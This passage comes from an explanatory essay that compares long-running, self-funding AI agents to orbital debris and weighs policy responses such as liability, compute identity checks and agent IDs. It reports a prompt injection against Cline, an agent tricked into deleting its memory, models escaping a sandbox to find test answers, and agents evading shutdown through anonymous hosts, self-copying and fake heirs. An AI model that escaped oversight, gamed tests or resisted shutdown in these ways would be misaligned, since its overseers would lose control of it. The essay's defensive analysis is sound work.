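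The study was meant to identify possible failures, not measure how often they happen. Scheduled jobs often failed on these agents until a software update on 10 February, two days after the hour-long exchange, so agents on a more reliable system might have talked for longer. Still, Ash's background programs kept running after the conversations ended, so forgotten jobs look like a more ordinary danger than agents that can't stop talking.

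### What a chain reaction would require

In a chain reaction, each event sets off more than one further event on average. *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (2026), a paper on systems in which events trigger more events, calls this average the branching ratio. If the ratio n is below one, a single event leads to a limited number of events, counting itself:

$$1 + n + n^2 + n^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-n}$$

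If each event triggers an average of 0.5 further events, there will be about two events in all, counting the first. A ratio of 0.9 gives about ten. With a ratio of 1.35, the tenth generation after the first event contains about 20 events, and every later generation is larger. The runaway condition that Lewis and Kessler calculated for satellites applies the same test to break-ups, which is whether the ratio exceeds one.

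When two agents answer every message from each other, each message draws exactly one reply, so the exchange continues without growing and its total cost rises steadily. If three agents share a channel and each answers every message from the other two, each message draws two replies, and a single greeting leads to 1,024 messages in the tenth round of replies. A limit on how many messages each agent can send per hour would stop this growth. Even without a limit, the number of agents would stay the same, whereas each collision in orbit adds objects.

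### The evidence from Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for agents, provides a large public record of agents reacting to one another. By 8 February 2026, its twelfth day, it held about 290,000 posts and 1.84 million comments, according to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026). Only 38,830 accounts had written a post and 18,285 a comment. By 31 July it held 3.25 million posts and 17.7 million comments, according to *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026).

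Those totals imply that posts fell from about 24,000 a day in the first twelve days to 17,000 afterwards, and comments from about 153,000 a day to 92,000. The fall in posts may have been steeper, because the first count leaves out posts repeated more than 1,000 times. In a lasting chain reaction, both daily rates would have kept rising.

However, an average over a long period can hide a short burst. Epidemic waves begin with a ratio above one and end below it, and some retweet chains have a ratio above one for their first minutes or hours. *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* shows that fitting one constant ratio to a record containing such a burst gives a figure just below one.

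Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, analysed 223,317 comments from Moltbook's first week. Each post drew about six comments on average, but most comments never got a direct reply, so the reaction tended to end after one step. Threads on Reddit, the site for humans that Moltbook resembles, went much deeper. The replies that did come on Moltbook usually arrived within seconds.

Eziz cautions that the way Moltbook ranks posts or limits activity could produce the same pattern. People were also behind some of the activity. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), existing evidence isn't enough to tell whether apparent communities of agents organised themselves or were bot farms under human control. Moltbook also shut down for 44 hours, which would have interrupted every exchange on the site at once, whereas nobody can pause collisions in orbit.

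An attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant, spread further. An attacker hid an instruction in the title of a problem report, which one of Cline's AI tools read, and then used other weaknesses to get a malicious package into an official update. The update installed an agent with full access on thousands of computers without their owners' consent, according to Krebs on Security. Nothing in that account suggests that these agents went on to install others.

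Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) came closer to a true chain reaction in the laboratory in *EVOMAL*. With three of the six models they tested, harmful code kept spreading through agents' shared tools after the researchers had removed the original.

It therefore seems possible to start a chain reaction deliberately, but there is no good evidence that ordinary agents start one by accident. Moltbook is only partly reassuring, because posting a comment takes almost no resources and commits nobody to anything. Agents that place orders or start other agents in response to one another could behave differently.

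### Messages, records and habits

Even a complete shutdown leaves the agent's past actions in place. Delegates have read that the conference is going ahead, and the hotel may refuse to refund some rooms. Lu notes that shutdown can't necessarily undo a change to another organisation's system or recover information that has left. If the company has a log of what the agent did, it can send a correction, and it can restore its own records if it has also kept the old values.

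Some of an agent's effects end up where its operator can't correct them. Ash posted an account of the deleted email on Moltbook, and another agent then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. Stopping Ash wouldn't have removed that entry.

*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) applies the debris metaphor to what remains in institutions after they withdraw an AI system. It lists six kinds of residue: lost trust, unsettled responsibility, weakened human skills, distorted data, routines built around the system, and lasting disadvantage for the people it treated unfairly. For example, a risk score can stay in a client's file and influence decisions long after the program that produced it is gone.

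Frimpong illustrates this with two cases, but the evidence for them is uneven. Between 2014 and 2017, Amazon developed a tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars. It learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", and Amazon abandoned it. Recruiters had seen the ratings, so habits they formed from them might have continued after the tool was gone, but Frimpong acknowledges that this is an inference. No independent account shows what happened to Amazon's hiring afterwards.

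The Dutch case is much better documented. From 2013 to 2019 the tax authority used an algorithm to flag possibly fraudulent claims for childcare benefit, and the algorithm treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. Some went bankrupt, and youth-protection services removed children from their homes in more than 1,600 cases. The government resigned in January 2021, and reports that year showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

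The Dutch case shows that harm can far outlast the system that contributed to it. It is weaker evidence for the claims about skills and routines, which Frimpong supports mainly with general research into automation. Officials made many of the harmful decisions, such as demanding repayment, so the algorithm wasn't the only cause. Neither system was an agent, and most of this residue doesn't multiply the way debris fragments do. Distorted data is a partial exception, because it can cause errors in later systems that learn from it.

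Frimpong proposes that an organisation withdrawing a system should keep a record of the system's decisions, review what went wrong, repair the damage, let people contest decisions and name someone who remains responsible. For the conference agent, it would probably be enough to list the messages sent, money committed and records changed on one page, and to name an employee who will deal with complaints.

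### Archiving and restarting

An operator can often save a stopped agent and restart it, whereas nobody can reassemble an exploded rocket stage. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* kept their instructions, personality and long-term memory in ordinary text files, with a separate log for each day. A copy of these files, with a note of the model and tools the agent used, preserves much of what made it useful. Flux took part in the later loop tests, so its owner had evidently restarted it after the false alarm.

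Archiving an agent's memory weakens the case against compulsory shutdown, because an agent shut down by mistake can be restored. It also means an operator doesn't need to keep an idle agent running just to preserve its memory. A mistaken shutdown can still hurt people who depend on the agent while it is down.

The archive has to be stored where the agent can't change it. In one test, a researcher used the display name of Ash's owner in a new private chat and persuaded Ash to delete its own files, including its memory. The archive also shouldn't contain working passwords or keys, because anyone who found it could then start the agent with its old access. If it includes personal data, such as the delegates' diets, the company may have to delete that part.

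Restarting an agent also has risks. The original model may no longer be available, and a newer one may interpret the same instructions differently. Lu recommends checking the configuration and any saved information before reuse, since a forgotten instruction could restart the old work. In two of the six frameworks that Khan tested, resuming from a saved state repeated an action the agent had already taken, which could lead the conference agent to book the same rooms twice. The company could restart its agent by reversing the gradual shutdown suggested for the purchasing agent. The agent would only draft its actions at first, and the company would restore its permissions one at a time.

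## Agents that pay their own way

Expiry notices and shutdown procedures need an operator who can respond to the notice or order the shutdown. A self-funding agent pays for its own computing with money it earns or was given, so it can keep running when there is no such operator. Unpaid bills stop some forgotten agents, but they won't stop a self-funding one while its money lasts.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe the extreme version. (One of the four authors is Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley.) A self-sovereign agent has four features:

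1. Operational independence: it performs tasks without anyone supervising it in real time.
2. Resource autonomy: it can get and spend enough money or computing to keep running without a fixed sponsor.
3. Persistence: it can move or copy itself between hosts, so no single company can easily shut it down.
4. Adaptive capability: it can change its methods and tools when conditions change.

Qu and colleagues assume that the agent keeps the goal its developer set, such as making money. It doesn't have to be conscious or choose its own goals.

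They expect agents to acquire these features in stages. At Level 1, a sponsor pays for the agent and can end it by withdrawing its access. At Level 2, the agent covers its own costs but still depends on one host, which can shut it down no matter how much money it has. At Level 3, it copies itself to new hosts faster than hosts remove it, and at Level 4, it also changes its methods when platforms act against it.

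An agent reaches Level 2 when its expected income R over some period at least equals its costs:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq M + T + S + F + W$$

The costs are the AI model (M), outside tools (T), servers and storage (S), payment fees (F) and work wasted on failed attempts (W). Qu and colleagues mention a model from the company MiniMax that can run an agent for about $1 an hour, or $168 a week. They also mention an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. If that agent had run at MiniMax's price with no other costs, its profit would have been about $32.

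One good week is weak evidence that an agent can support itself. An agent that only breaks even on average will eventually go bankrupt, because its income varies and a long enough run of bad weeks will come. To keep running for long, it needs a steady surplus or a large reserve.

In April 2026, Qu and colleagues saw weak earning power as a major obstacle. They cited the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects, where even leading agents succeeded only about 2.5% of the time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the same index. The obstacle is therefore much smaller now, although the index measures the quality of the work, not profit. An agent built on Fable also depends on Anthropic, which can refuse to serve it. An agent needs a model that anyone can download if it is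 to outlast any one company.

### How close existing projects come

Qu and colleagues knew of no agent with all four features, but several projects have some of them.

| Project | What it provides | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | A chatbot with a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet | Its income depends on speculative tokens |
| Spore.fun | Agents that sell tokens, pay for computing and create successors | They share one kind of income and one environment |
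| ElizaOS | Software for building agents with wallets | Each developer decides how independent an agent is |
| solana.ai | Tools that let agents trade, pay and buy computing | An agent still has to find an income |

Spore.fun, which started in 2024, comes closest to having agents that pay their own way. Its agents support themselves by issuing their own crypto tokens, and some lineages died out when market conditions became unfavorable. The experiment ran for only five generations. solana.ai, which opened in November 2026, lets agents buy computing without a person approving each purchase (Faisal, 2026, *Solana Launches solana.ai, Letting AI Agents Trade, Pay and Buy Compute*). This removes a practical barrier to agents obtaining their own resources, but they still need something to sell to fund their purchases.

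Spore.fun's agents keep their keys in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the computer's owner can't read. The owner can still switch off the computer, and the seal only makes it harder to tell which program to stop. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* therefore goes too far when it concludes that nobody can stop an agent with such protection. A blockchain can prevent anyone from closing the agent's wallet, but large AI models don't run on blockchains, so the agent still has to rent computers somewhere.

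In the summer of 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment with no internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models and data, to find the answers to the test (Center for a New American Security [CNAS], 2026). But they were still running on OpenAI's own computers, so OpenAI could switch them off.

### What it costs to run forever

An agent stops as soon as nobody pays for its computing, unlike a debris fragment at 1,000 kilometres, which can orbit for a thousand years at no cost. Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, argues in the newsletter Hyperdimensional that the cost of computing is the only built-in limit on how far agents can multiply. People would have to create almost every other limit themselves.

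Running costs limit how many copies of an agent can last, whereas debris fragments stay in orbit at no cost. If all the copies together earn $1 million a year and each costs $10,000 a year to run, no more than 100 can keep running for long.

But the research group Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

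Suppose an agent costs $10,000 a year to run today, a little more than it would at MiniMax's price. If the cost keeps falling 13-fold a year, it will be 10,000 ÷ 13<sup>t</sup> dollars a year after t years, and the bill for all future years adds up to

$$\int_0^\infty \frac{10{,}000}{13^t}\,dt = \frac{10{,}000}{\ln 13} \approx 3{,}900$$

So $3,900 would be enough to run the agent forever, without any income or interest. Even if the cost only halved every year, $14,400 would be enough. At the faster rate of decline, the $500 in Zittrain's example of a curse would support an agent that costs about $1,280 a year today, or $3.50 a day.

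This calculation depends above all on the agent switching to a cheaper model whenever one appears, because Epoch AI's estimate is for a level of performance, not a particular model. An agent that kept its first model would save money only through cuts to that model's price, and it would stop running if the provider retired the model.

Prices also have to keep falling. The fund never holds more than 4.7 months' worth of computing at the current price, so the agent would run out of money if prices stayed level for five months. A larger donation could remove most of this risk. If the agent started with $10,000 and prices fell for two years before levelling off, it would have about $6,100 left, enough to pay its bill of $59 a year for another century.

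The other costs in the break-even formula may not fall at the same rate. If $500 of the $10,000 went on storage, payment fees and other things that never got cheaper, the $3,900 would last about a year. Paying $500 a year forever would take $12,500 invested at 4% after inflation. Computing would then be a small part of the total cost, and the agent would need a much larger gift or some income.

Falling computing prices help an agent that runs on money it was given more than one that has to earn its income. Ball expects agents to compete for freelance jobs until the pay barely covers their computing. If every competitor's costs fall 13-fold, the pay will probably fall too. An agent that only harasses somebody has no earnings to lose, so it keeps the whole saving.

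An agent may earn more from crime than from legitimate work. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent whose goal is steady revenue could drift into spam or fraud even if its developer intended something harmless. Ball suggests that agents could search leaked and public data for secrets and use them for blackmail. An agent might also steal computing by breaking into other people's servers, and then running out of money would no longer stop it. But models capable enough to cover their own costs often need powerful machines, and the owner of a hijacked machine has a reason to investigate a higher bill.

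Running out of money doesn't have to stop an agent permanently either. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* points out that an agent on a blockchain freezes when its wallet is empty, and that anyone can revive it decades later by sending it money. This assumes that somebody has kept its files and that a host will still run them. Someone new could also revive PlugX, but the buyer of a $7 address gained control of the malware. Someone who pays a frozen agent's bill may have no control over what it does next.

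### Banning the agents or banning their release

Ball thinks self-sovereign agents are inevitable because businesses want most of the abilities involved. Any capable agent with a long-term goal also has a reason to keep its computing power, money and copies, since losing them would make the goal harder to reach. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues likewise expect a vast economy of agents, closely connected to the human one, to emerge unplanned.

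This is a reasonable argument that some such agents will exist, but not that there will be many. Qu and colleagues also doubt that anyone can prevent them, but accept that pressure from governments and cloud companies would make them rarer. Ball himself thinks it is deeply unclear how many there will be.

Ball opposes a full ban, comparing it to the American war on drugs. Some self-sovereign agents may do useful work, and shutting them all out of the legal economy would push them towards crime. Ball also thinks people may need more freely downloadable models to defend themselves, but an agent can use the same models to become independent of any AI company.

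The comparison with drugs is an argument against banning the agents, but not against banning their release, because punishing the person who releases an agent doesn't stop the agent from taking lawful work. Ball seems to have some sympathy for a ban on release, and writes that deliberate release may one day be a crime. Some people, several of them wealthy, have told Ball that they intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents, either as performance art or because they believe that software can't be dangerous.

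*Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes a stricter rule, a fictional technical standard from 2035 that requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. The paper compares this to laws against abandoning animals. A government could adopt the principle by making it illegal to leave an agent without an owner.

CNAS's *Sovereign Agents*, a report by Ben Hayum with Janet Egan and Caleb Withers, favors liability. The report's main concern is agents that never stop, according to Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026). It asks Congress to make people who release such agents liable for the harm that follows, according to *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post by an AI agent and therefore a weak source.

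Qu and colleagues doubt that liability will deter everyone. Release can be cheap and anonymous, and people who do it out of conviction or malice may not care about the law. But their own account suggests that it would deter many of the others. They describe three ways of dividing an agent's earnings:

| Arrangement | Who gets the money | What links the agent to its developer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent wallets | Each copy keeps its earnings | Possibly nothing |
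| Shared wallet | Developer and copies draw on the same money | The wallet |
| Taxation | Each copy sends part of its surplus to the developer | The payments |

They expect the two profitable arrangements to appear first. Both leave a trail of payments that investigators can follow, and a shared wallet also lets the developer stop the agents by withdrawing the money. Liability would be least effective against someone who isn't seeking a profit.

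It would also have to cover carelessness. A person who gives an agent $3,900 and forgets about it has not decided to release anything, but the result is much the same. As a precaution, the owner could set up the agent's wallet before it starts so that unspent money is returned on a fixed date unless the owner renews it.

### Cutting off computing and money

Qu and colleagues would focus on the companies whose services an agent needs. Cloud providers could watch for unusual patterns in how programs rent computers by themselves, and other services could charge more for fully automated accounts or require a person to complete some steps. These measures don't depend on finding the person who released the agent.

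Computing providers could also verify their customers' identities, as banks do, before renting out machines. They could then contact the customer if an agent caused harm. Ball thinks nobody should be able to open an anonymous account with access to large-scale computing.

Checks that apply only to "large-scale" use could miss agents spread across many small accounts. An agent that costs $1 an hour spends about $720 a month. If checks began at $10,000 a month, somebody could run a thousand of these agents, each through its own account, without triggering a check. To detect this, the provider would have to notice that the accounts used the same wallet or ran the same program.

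Agents could also use providers that don't ask who their customers are. Qu and colleagues list services that already accept cryptocurrency for AI models and computing. An agent could keep running if just one provider accepted it, even if every reputable provider refused.

Making the remaining providers more expensive would help for a while, but refusing service altogether has a more lasting effect. If identity checks pushed agents to hosts that charged ten times the normal price, and prices fell 13-fold a year, the agents would be paying the old price again after about 11 months.

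Freezing an agent's money is another way to stop it. Nobody can close a cryptocurrency wallet the way a bank can close an account, but solana.ai's payment tool uses USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, and the company that issues USDC can freeze what a particular wallet holds. An agent could avoid this by holding a currency without an issuer, such as bitcoin, but bitcoin's value might swing widely. If the $3,900 lost half its value on the first day, it would pay for only about three months.

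According to Hermes, the CNAS report proposes a public-private body modelled on the coalition that fought the Conficker worm. That coalition never got rid of the worm, which ran on its victims' machines without paying for them. The model is better suited to self-funding agents, because they stop when they lose their computing. It would work no better against agents that steal computing than it did against Conficker.

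### How an agent ID would work

Ball wants every agent to have a permanent identifier, like a Social Security number. Hadfield and her colleagues propose a registry that would link each agent to a responsible person. Ball's version would also include agents with no responsible person and mark them as such.

Suppose an agent applies for work on a freelance site. A registrar has given it a number and a secret key, and the agent uses the key to sign its application. The site checks the signature, then looks up whether a person is responsible for the agent and whether the registrar has banned it. If the agent later cheats a customer, a court can make the registrar name the responsible person. If there is no such person, the registrar bans the number and payment companies freeze the agent's money.

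Services could also use the number to decide what an agent may do. Ball would let agents without an owner sell services but not buy houses or operate bulldozers. One advantage over a general ban is that a lawful agent has something to lose by breaking the rules.

Giving agents IDs doesn't stop one from pretending to be human. Ball therefore wants people to have identifiers too, but also wants to preserve anonymous speech, so a social media site might learn only that a human opened the account. That person could later give the account to an agent, which could use it to harass people.

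A ban also has little effect if a new number is easy to get. Suppose an agent earns $200 from each fraud before the registrar bans it, and a new number costs $1. The agent can buy another number and carry on. If every agent without an owner had to leave a $1,000 deposit, which it lost when banned, the agent would lose about $800 on each fraud. Qu and colleagues consider a similar bond or compulsory insurance for agents that can legally hold assets and be sued. They warn that full legal personhood could let the people behind an agent escape responsibility, and they would keep those people liable for harm they enabled.

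It is also hard to decide what the number should identify. If each copy has its own number, banning one leaves the rest running. Ball considers tying the number to the AI model instead, so that enough crimes by agents using one model would lead to a ban on all self-sovereign agents using it. That would ban agents that had committed no crimes, and an agent could easily avoid the ban by changing models, as the one in the funding example keeps doing.

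The human an agent is linked to may also be fake. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, two imaginary teams take turns, one improving the 2035 standard and the other attacking it. The defenders add an official proof of death, so that an agent passes to an heir when its owner dies. The attackers bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead, and the defenders respond with more witnesses and a waiting period. In the end, an agent hires people to pass the identity checks and names a nonexistent human as its heir, which leaves it with perfect paperwork and no real owner.

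This is a thought experiment, and real registrars could insist on meeting people in person. But that would cost more and discourage many small operators from registering. Even an accurate ID, if it names no person, can show which agent did the damage without settling who should pay for it. *Sovereign Agents* (2026), an academic paper with the same title as the CNAS report, argues that responsibility for such agents is spread across designers, infrastructure providers and everyone who takes part in the system.

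Nobody has built a system like Ball's. Ball doubts that the US government could lead the work, because it lacks the competence and Americans distrust federal identification schemes.

### Deliberate release and the destruction of satellites

Disposal rules have a similar weakness, since they don't stop a state that intends to create debris. In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites, Fengyun-1C, with a missile. The test left more than 3,000 trackable fragments at an altitude of around 850 kilometres. That is roughly as many pieces as NASA's remedy had prevented on the Delta rocket, whose stages would have left about 3,300 more catalogued pieces if they had kept exploding at their old rate after 1981.

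States have tried to deal with such tests through promises. In April 2022 the United States pledged not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests, and that December the UN General Assembly called on other countries to do the same. Neither step is binding. But only four countries had destroyed satellites in tests by then, and governments can usually tell who launched a missile, so other countries would usually know if one broke its promise.

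Someone who releases an agent may need only a downloadable model and a few thousand dollars, and can stay anonymous. Promises between governments won't bind the people who told Ball of their plans. Laws against release might deter people who have money and a reputation to lose, or who expect a share of the earnings. For anyone else, the defence has to work after the release. This is possible because an agent needs a host every day and the hosting can be cut off, whereas a fragment of debris stays in orbit without any support that someone could withdraw.
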